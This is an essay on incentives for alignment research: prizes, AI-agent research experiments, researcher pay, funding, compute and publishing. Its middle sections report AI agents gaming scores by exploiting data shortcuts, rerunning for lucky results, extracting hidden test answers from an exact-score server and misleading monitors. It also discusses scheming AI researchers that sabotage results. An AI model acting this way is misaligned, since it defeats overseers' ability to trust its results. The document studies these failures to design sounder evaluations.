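Suppose a funder receives 100 entries, of which 10 are sound, and its judges accept 90% of the sound entries and 5% of the others. It rewards about 9 sound entries and 4 or 5 unsound ones. If a larger bonus attracts another 100 unsound entries, the funder rewards about 9 or 10 unsound entries, more than half of the total. If the judges accept only 1% of unsound entries, the extra entries raise the unsound share of the winners from 9% to 17%. The same bonus therefore wastes much more money when results are hard to check, even though researchers respond to it in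 the same way.

### Rewards for being first

Competition can also lower the quality of research that does get published. Scientists get most of the credit for a discovery if they publish first. In the model in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), a scientist who spends longer on a project improves the work but risks a rival publishing first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them the most.

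They tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database with standard measures of quality. The most promising proteins attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first, which makes it less likely that quality fell simply because the promising proteins were harder to study.

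If a grand prize in alignment goes to whoever solves a problem first, entrants may cut their checking short to win, especially on important problems. In structural biology, readers can at least see from the quality measures that somebody rushed. Most alignment results have no such measures, so a rushed result might pass as a careful one, which would strengthen the incentive to rush. ARC avoided some of this by setting a deadline and awarding prizes to many proposals. A funder could also pay part of a prize only after another team had repeated the result.

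### Historical prizes and medals

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded for new farm machinery at its shows between 1839 and 1939. Funders often offer prizes in fields that are already growing, which makes the prizes look more effective than they are. For part of the period, the society avoided this by rotating the prizes between types of machine on a fixed schedule, so which types had a prize in a given year did not depend on how promising they looked.

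The prizes drew many entrants and increased patenting, and the increase was not just inventors switching from one type of machine to another. Medals had more effect than money. A medal probably helped a manufacturer sell machines, so it could be worth more than a modest cash prize.

This is some of the best evidence that prizes cause innovation, but the conditions were favourable. Judges could try a plough in a field, and farmers could see whether it worked. Alignment research has no equivalent market of customers for the winning technique. A medal could still help a researcher get a job or a grant if employers or funders trusted the judges, which is a reason to build a panel's reputation as well as offer large prizes.

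Many well-known prizes share these favourable conditions. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists prizes since 1714 that set a technical or intellectual goal in advance, with amounts in 2022 dollars:

| Prize | Goal | Amount | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude Prize, 1714 | Finding a ship's position at sea | $5.7 million | John Harrison |
| Orteig Prize, 1919 | Flying non-stop between New York and Paris | $440,000 | Charles Lindbergh |
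| Kremer Prize, 1959 | Human-powered flight | $520,000 | Paul MacCready |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 | Driverless vehicles | $3.1 million | A team from Stanford |

Anyone could see whether an aeroplane had crossed the Atlantic or a driverless car had finished the course. A mathematical proof is harder to judge, and only one of the seven Millennium Prizes on AI Impacts' list of prizes had a winner. AI Impacts spent only 10 to 12 hours on the list and calls it incomplete. People also remember successful prizes better than failed ones, and a list of winners cannot show what inventors would have done without the money.

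Prizes for past work don't need a goal set in advance, so they may suit alignment better. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied scientific topics since 1970 and found that topics gained many more papers, citations and new researchers after one of their researchers won such a prize. But a committee may pick a topic because it is about to grow, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. Some may also have come from neighbouring topics. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) found that a prize can reduce the attention other scientists pay to work close to the winner's. If the same happened in alignment, prizes for corrigibility might draw researchers away from other alignment problems, and a funder who counted only new papers on corrigibility would overestimate the gain.

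## Experiments that reward AI systems for alignment research

Economists who study scientists rarely see which shortcuts a scientist considered or which results they left out. Anyone who uses an AI system as a researcher can read its code, its submissions and often its reasoning. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators gave alignment problems with a numerical score to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents earned no money, but the researchers instructed them to raise the score. The agents' logs therefore show how a persistent researcher games a safety measure, and how often.

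### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model teaches a stronger one. The weak model reads pairs of chatbot answers and picks the one in each pair that it expects people to prefer, but it makes many mistakes. The strong model, which is about eight times as large, learns from these choices. The researcher's task is to find a training method that makes the strong model better than its teacher.

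The score is the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). A student scores 0 if it is no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

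The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this turned their test data into validation data. Because the data helped guide the choice of method, it no longer measured that method independently.

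The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague idea, such as giving some training examples more weight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar methods and reached a PGR almost three times the human score but far below 0.97. Human entrants also converged in the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

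### Four ways of gaming the score

Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of gaming, none of which they had predicted:

- Shortcuts in the data: in a mathematics version of the task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In a coding version, agents worked out which language model had written each program, and which models' programs were more often right.
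- Lucky runs: training involves random choices, so the same method gives slightly different results each time. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
- Extracting the answers: an agent changed its prediction for one test question, left the others alone and checked whether the PGR rose.
- Running the programs: the student had to judge whether a program was correct by learning from the teacher. Agents wrote tests and ran the program instead.

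The third trick works because the server reports exact scores. If a test has 1,000 questions and the gap between the teacher and the best possible student is 20 percentage points, one more correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005. From that small gain, the agent can learn the right answer to that question. The agents used the trick on the five questions they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues tried to close the loopholes, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, they planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so those entries do not account for the 0.97.

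Running a program is normally an excellent way to check it, and it counted as gaming here only because the task stood for future problems whose answers nobody can check directly. A contest's rules therefore have to explain what the task represents, because an entrant who sees only the score may solve it in a way that would be useless for those future problems.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

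Wen and colleagues developed the methods on chat answers because the mathematics and coding versions were easier to game. They then applied two of the agents' methods to those versions, changing only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, because it relied on the strong model's existing knowledge, which was weaker for code.

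Neither result guarantees that a method will work on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and the half-point gain could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that their trial setup was too simple, but they also warn that agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

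The tests included harder or unfamiliar questions to catch methods that had merely adapted to the training data, but some shortcuts worked on those questions too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods on entirely new datasets. A funder could withhold such a dataset until after the deadline, much as AIcrowd generated new networks for its final scores.

### Ten known failures and 28 human researchers

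Many common alignment failures already have public tests, though in August 2026 Anthropic described measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of these failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour.

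Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests. They measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that leaves any test unimproved scores zero, so agents could not succeed by perfecting one test and ignoring the others.

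*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the same paper, reports that the best method for each failure closed 82% of the gap for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. These methods also improved on the original model in a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke another to misbehave. When agents worked on only one test, their gains did not carry over in this way.

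For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues carried out the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. The best human idea closed 10% of the gap for jailbreaks and 12% for sycophancy. For three failures, no human idea scored above zero after Chen and colleagues disqualified those that damaged the model's general abilities.

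The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If chance typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high. The result is good evidence that agents can search cheaply for improvements on a clear measure, but much weaker evidence that they have better ideas than the researchers.

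In a further test, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. But every group had also read a survey of published research, so none worked without human ideas. In the main experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a published technique.

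Chen and colleagues made the agents more original by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. The winning methods then scored at least as well as before on the main tests. In the audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A funder who pays extra for originality may likewise get more of it without knowing whether the results will be safer.

### Safeguards against gaming

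Chen and colleagues designed their experiment with gaming in mind. They used five main safeguards:

- The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, and the operating system kept the hidden test out of their reach.
- Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method. The text could not change after the results came in.
- Two AI monitors checked each method before it ran. One read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model, and the other rejected code that differed from the description.
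- A method scored nothing if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
- After each run, another monitor read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

The last check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved misleading the monitors, with some overlap. One of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

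The true rate may be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases and the final reviewer was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The agents could also do well through honest work in this experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. A prize for a problem nobody can solve may invite far more gaming than a prize for a hard one.

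The check on general abilities was the weakest safeguard. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check used only 200 questions, too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the ten drops could be due to chance, but all ten together probably are not. Chen and colleagues write in one version of the paper that the methods preserve general capability, and in the other that they "largely" preserve it.

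This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort moves away from whatever the reward measures poorly. The agents gained nothing by preventing losses in the model's other abilities that were too small for the check to detect. A funder could deduct points for every loss or use a more precise test. Halving the smallest detectable drop takes about four times as many questions, or 800 instead of 200.

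Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But this time the agent was trying to raise the Petri audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

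### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without giving them a score to optimize. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a type of prediction model has changed, which is not alignment research.

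The two agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents had drawn large conclusions from small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and then argued that no signals of the changes existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

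Each agent could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Each agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts. A contest that lets entrants choose their judges could have the same problem. The experiment cannot show whether AI reviewers would make good judges, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

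Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was poor. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to gaming, because it let the agent finish a paper without solving the problem. The rules may have encouraged early settling, since the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure.

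Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into similar problems, which makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused them. Newer models may do better.

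### Which alignment research people can evaluate

In April 2025, before any of these experiments, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguished three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | A case from the contests and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a clear measure improved | Raising the PGR |
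| "Normal science" | They ask whether the data support a claim, whether it makes new predictions, and whether the mathematics is right | The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote |
| Conceptual research | They mostly have to think about it, without decisive experiments or proofs | Many of the arguments about which ELK proposals would work |

The last column does not come from Carlsmith. He argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much poorer record with conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. Much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, so he is fairly optimistic that people can tell good empirical work from bad, though less easily than they can read a score. AI systems could then do a huge amount of empirical work, including testing better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

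Carlsmith describes two approaches to evaluation. One is to judge the output, perhaps with help from other AI systems, though he doubts that such help would enable ordinary online workers to evaluate new work in string theory. The other is to judge the process that produced the output. For example, people might study how an AI researcher behaves on tasks with reliable checks and use this to predict its behaviour on tasks without them, much as a funder relies on a scientist's track record.

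Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, are less optimistic about empirical work. Researchers cannot safely test whether a dangerous system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so they have to test substitutes, such as whether it is honest in an artificial situation. They must then judge what the results imply about real use, and they may consistently judge wrongly. Physicists eventually gave up their belief in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because experiments contradicted it. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct an error if it leads them to release a dangerous system.

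Combining results is also difficult. Suppose a reader initially thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, then reads ten papers that each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of danger is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. Paying for each result separately gives researchers no reason to check the assumption they share.

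Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. He replies that evaluation problems also slow down capability research and other sciences, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve them. But he accepts that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the solutions may come too late for alignment. He also considers the common arguments that empirical methods can't solve alignment, but does not find them decisive.

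Another objection is that an AI doing research might scheme, secretly working against the people it is supposed to help by, for example, sabotaging its results or withholding good ideas. Carlsmith agrees that this would call for much stricter evaluation. He suggests that scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, that researchers might detect or prevent it, or that they might get useful work even from a scheming system. He finds the last option "quite scary" because it probably depends on judging the output very well.

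Carlsmith's optimism about normal science also applies less well to reward schemes that must decide quickly. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A scientific field can recover from such errors over many years, but a prize panel usually has to decide within a few months. Later payments, as in the rolling hindsight prize, would make more use of the scientific process that Carlsmith trusts.

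### What carries over to human researchers

The weaknesses in a score carry over most directly to contests for people. A server that leaks answers will leak them to anyone who sends the right predictions, and a shortcut in the data works for a person as well as for an AI system. Many human entrants also now use agents, so a contest organiser should expect the same tricks.

The agents' 2.4% rate of gaming is weak evidence of how often people would do the same. Unlike an agent, a scientist who extracted test answers could lose a job and colleagues' trust. But people also need money, which agents don't, and a large prize may tempt someone who would otherwise follow the rules. The experiments did not vary the size of the reward to see how gaming changed.

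Agents might also discover in an afternoon a weakness that people, who need a week for each attempt, would never find. A contest could therefore seem sound for years and fail once entrants start using AI systems. Organisers can look for such weaknesses first by letting agents attack a scoring system before the contest opens. Chen and colleagues paid $4 an hour for each agent's use of the model. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. That is little compared with a $100,000 prize, though agents may still miss tricks that people would find.

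Some of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect from AI agents doing research are less common in human researchers. Training on human approval pushes agents towards work that looks right, so their remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model share blind spots, and an agent can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that lets the model recognise it is being tested. Human researchers also share assumptions and try to please reviewers, but they differ more from one another and produce less work for reviewers to check.

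The experiments cannot show whether rewards attract researchers to alignment, because an AI agent works on whatever its instructions specify. It does not compare salaries, avoid contests it expects to lose, or lose interest because somebody starts paying for the work. Studying parity with capability work therefore requires evidence about people.

The experiments suggest that human work on designing evaluations could become more valuable. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck will shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without gaming them. If they are right, a funder might get more from paying people to build such evaluations than from paying for higher scores on existing ones.

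## Pay, funding and recognition for safety and capability researchers

An AI agent works on the problem it is given, but a person compares jobs before choosing one. Whether that person gives anything up by choosing alignment over capability work depends on pay, computing power and money for experiments, and who notices the results.

### Salaries and shares

OpenAI does not publish its salaries, but US law requires it to report them when it hires from abroad. According to Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*, the 2025 filings list base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists and $210,000 to $460,000 for research engineers. Safety and capability staff with the same title may well earn similar salaries, but the filings are not enough to confirm this because the job titles do not show who works on safety.

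Some non-profits come close to these salaries. The testing organisation METR offers up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. That is more than any research engineer's salary in the OpenAI filings and 73% of the highest research scientist's salary. METR mainly measures what models can do, so its pay is only a rough guide to what alignment researchers earn.

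The larger gap is in company shares, which non-profits cannot offer. OpenAI's 4,000 or so employees received shares worth $1.5 million each on average in 2025. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI*, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that this was 34 times the average for similar technology companies in the year before they went public. A few very large grants can raise an average, so the typical employee probably received less.

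Medians are more informative. Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data, reports a median share grant of $4.09 million for newly hired senior AI research scientists, more than double the figure for machine-learning engineers at the same level, although base salaries are similar. Among private San Francisco-area companies that have raised at least $1 billion, the 90th percentile for the most senior hires is $45 million to $60 million. Pave takes its data from employers' own pay systems, which is better than a survey, but its job categories do not separate safety from capability either.

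The largest offers go to very few people, and an ordinary researcher choosing between two jobs does not have one. Antena 3 reports that technology companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and sometimes more than $1 billion, to hire leading AI experts away from rivals. Meta paid $14 billion in a deal for the startup Scale AI, whose head, Alexandr Wang, came to run Meta's AI division.

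### A 2023 calculation of the sacrifice

A 2023 calculation addresses whether a self-interested researcher would choose to work on alignment. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much money people accept for a small extra risk of death. Typical estimates are $5 million to $8 million, and the calculation uses $6.5 million.

Suppose a researcher believes there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone. Removing the whole risk would be worth 20% of $6.5 million to them, or $1.3 million, but no researcher can expect to do that alone. The calculation assumes a 5% chance that the researcher's work will lower the risk by 5 percentage points, which makes the work worth 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million = $16,250.

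A graduate student on a $35,000 stipend gives up $88,000 a year compared with a software engineer on $123,000, or $440,000 over five years. Fear for one's own life does not come close to covering this loss, but two adjustments narrow the gap. The first uses five times the usual value of a life, because well-paid people spend more on their own safety. The second adds 150 friends and acquaintances, each valued at a tenth of the researcher's own life, because people also care about others.

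| Whose lives count | Value of doing alignment work |
|---|---|
| The researcher's own | $16,250 |
| The researcher's own, at five times the usual value | $81,250 |
| 150 friends and acquaintances, at a tenth each | $243,750 |
| The same 150 people, at five times the usual value | $1.2 million |
| Everyone alive, at $20 million each | $400 trillion |

Only the last two rows exceed $440,000. By this calculation, the average researcher probably has a stronger incentive to do capability work, while someone who cares about all lives equally has an overwhelming reason to choose alignment.

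The assumed effect of one person's work is far too large. If each researcher reduced the risk by an expected 0.25 percentage points, 80 researchers would eliminate the entire 20% risk, and the field passed that size long ago. Rethink Priorities estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety by 2022, or about 1,550 years of full-time work. If 1,000 researchers together halve the risk instead, each removes 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $650 to a researcher who thinks only of their own life. Counting the 150 other people at five times the usual value gives about $49,000, less than one year of the lost income. For a researcher who cares about everyone, the value is still an absurdly large $16 trillion.

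The income comparison is also doubtful because it measures the income lost by going to graduate school, and a student who writes a thesis on capability gives up the same $88,000 a year. The source acknowledges that its argument depends mostly on the assumption that capability work pays more, and that it found no salary figures for the two kinds of work. A second example, with invented salaries, is closer to the real choice because it compares independent alignment work at $90,000 with capability work at $250,000.

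### The same comparison with 2026 pay

The sacrifice is much larger in dollars on current figures. The table includes the median grant of $4.09 million, assumed to pay out evenly over four years, and a base salary of $321,000, the median Pave reports for machine-learning engineers at the same level.

| Comparison | Safety job | Alternative | Yearly gap | Alternative as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
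| 2023: graduate student and software engineer | $35,000 | $123,000 | $88,000 | 3.5 |
| 2023: independent alignment and capability research | $90,000 | $250,000 | $160,000 | 2.8 |
| 2026: METR's top salary and OpenAI's top base salary | $503,000 | $685,000 | $182,000 | 1.4 |
| 2026: METR's top salary and a typical senior research scientist, with shares | $503,000 | $1.34 million | $840,000 | 2.7 |
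| 2026: METR's top salary and OpenAI's top base salary, with average shares | $503,000 | $2.19 million | $1.68 million | 4.3 |

Over five years, the gap in the last row is $8.4 million, 19 times the figure in the 2023 calculation. But if each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, the sacrifice depends on the multiple in the last column, and today's METR researcher gives up little more than the graduate student did. Shares are also riskier than a salary because they may lose value before the employee can sell them. If a cautious employee values them at half their stated worth, the last multiple drops to 2.9.

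A safety researcher inside a lab can avoid the financial sacrifice by accepting the lab's shares. The shares may let them match capability researchers' pay, but they also tie the researcher's wealth to the success of the company's products. That conflict of interest led some people to propose paying evaluators in cash.

METR cannot fill its jobs even at $503,000. Its founder Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, says it can raise enough money to grow to many times its present 35 staff but is short of people. Perhaps few people have the skills, in which case training would help more than higher pay. Or enough people have them but most have better offers, in which case METR is short of money after all, because it would need far more to compete with jobs that come with shares.

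Some evidence supports each reading. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it, 金融界 reports. If one in twenty of them moved to safety organisations, that would be 65 people, nearly twice METR's staff. But signing a letter is much easier than giving up a seven-figure income, so the number who would move may be far smaller. If the problem is instead skills, people need a way to acquire them. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that take applicants from outside the usual routes and pay them a stipend or cover their costs. Most do not ask for a doctorate, but many accept applications only for a short period once or twice a year. Myers knew of no major funder that paid scientists simply to retrain, so AI safety may be ahead of medical research here.

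AI staff also change jobs often. Pave found that 21.8% of non-managerial AI staff left their employers in the past year, compared with 16.8% of software engineers at the same companies. Each departure gives safety organisations a chance to recruit, but newly hired research scientists earn base salaries up to 10% higher than existing colleagues, so a non-profit that set its salaries a year ago may already be paying below the market.

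### Money for safety organisations

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Some of the 2026 money will pay for several years of work, so the total overstates what the field can spend in 2026.

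Coefficient Giving's largest grant for AI safety went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states the aim as bringing rigorous alignment research to "(closer to) even footing with the frontier labs". Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base sum, part of which will go to other alignment researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions reward growth rather than findings, and the whole grant is push funding.

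Resolution seeks only limited parity with the labs. It wants a large team that works fast, with AI systems doing part of the theoretical reasoning and enough chips for small and medium experiments, but it plans no large training runs. It promises pay well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, but says it will not match the equity that labs give.

| Recipient | Money | What it covers |
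|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Alignment and control research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data on AI progress and its economics |
| Institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to begin with | Bringing leading mathematicians into AI safety |
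| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million | About 60 projects |

The first four grants come from Coefficient Giving. The fifth has many backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. AI companies are paying for some alignment research that they do not control. The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of 60 projects, which would pay one person METR's top salary for little more than a year. But university salaries are much lower than METR's, and the project also gives researchers computing power and advice from UK AISI's scientists.

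These sums are tiny beside the industry's spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about a thousand times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The ratio exaggerates the gap in research spending, because the same analysis finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading labs, and much of it serves customers. OpenAI's share grants are a closer comparison. At $1.5 million for each of 4,000 people, they came to about $6 billion in 2025. That is six times Coefficient Giving's planned commitment, although the recipients include OpenAI's own safety staff.

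Much of the expected new funding for safety research depends on the labs' success. Resolution hopes for large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If those donations arrive, safety budgets will rise and fall with the value of AI companies. A slowdown that lowered share prices would then cut funding for safety research just when labs had the most time to use its findings.

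### Computing power

OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, then disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered a fixed amount. If a lab's computing power triples every year, 20% of one year's total is less than 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the total a year after that. To keep safety researchers level with their colleagues, a pledge has to be a share of current computing power.

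Anthropic has started to publish the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the labs divide their computing power. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

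Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, some safety research depends more on people than on chips, so a fair division of computing power need not be equal. The figures cover a single week, and Anthropic produced them itself. Still, 6% is far below the minimums of 25% or a third that some people have proposed. It is also a little below the roughly 9% of research computing power that racing labs give to safety in Gan's model of the takeoff period.

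Extra computing power for safety research can come from customers instead of capability teams. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. If customers would gain a lot from the finished technology, that delay is a large loss, and it is better to take the computing power from them. If they would gain less, capability research should contribute too.

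In Gan's main case, moving computing power from customers to safety early in the period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. So in this model, safety researchers could get far more computing power without taking any from capability teams. But a regulator imposes this division, and a lab that adopted it alone would lose customers to rivals.

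### Publication and peer review

Safety results are harder to recognise than capability results, so some of the praise for alignment work goes to work that only looks useful. Researchers can deceive themselves as well as others about which work is useful.

Inside labs, the freedom to publish partly makes up for this. In Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, an AI model sorted the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by subject. The share about safety fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke doubts that the numbers reflect the labs' real priorities, and one commenter noted that they leave out Anthropic's separate alignment research blog, which probably explains some of Anthropic's decline. Another commenter pointed out that labs often publish safety work but rarely publish work that improves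 their leading models, so the counts are a poor measure of effort. This difference also suggests that a safety researcher in a lab can build a public reputation while a capability colleague's best work stays secret. However, safety researchers at Google DeepMind have told Finke that permission to publish is becoming harder to get.

Outside the labs, alignment researchers have few good places to publish. The plans for the Alignment Journal, a new venue for the field, describe the problems with the existing options. Machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capability gains, and their reviewers are rushed. Workshops accept alignment papers, but these don't count as formal publications when a researcher applies for a job. Journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get close expert attention, and universities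 give no credit for posts. Outsiders do look at traditional measures; for example, one critic of the AI Alignment Awards panel began by counting the judges' papers at leading conferences.

*An Alignment Journal*, the journal's first announcement, describes peer review as a public good that is undersupplied because reviewers gain little from it. The journal therefore plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible formula, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, with both amounts doubled for an excellent review. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The journal expects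 to spend about $3,000 per paper on average, and estimates that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

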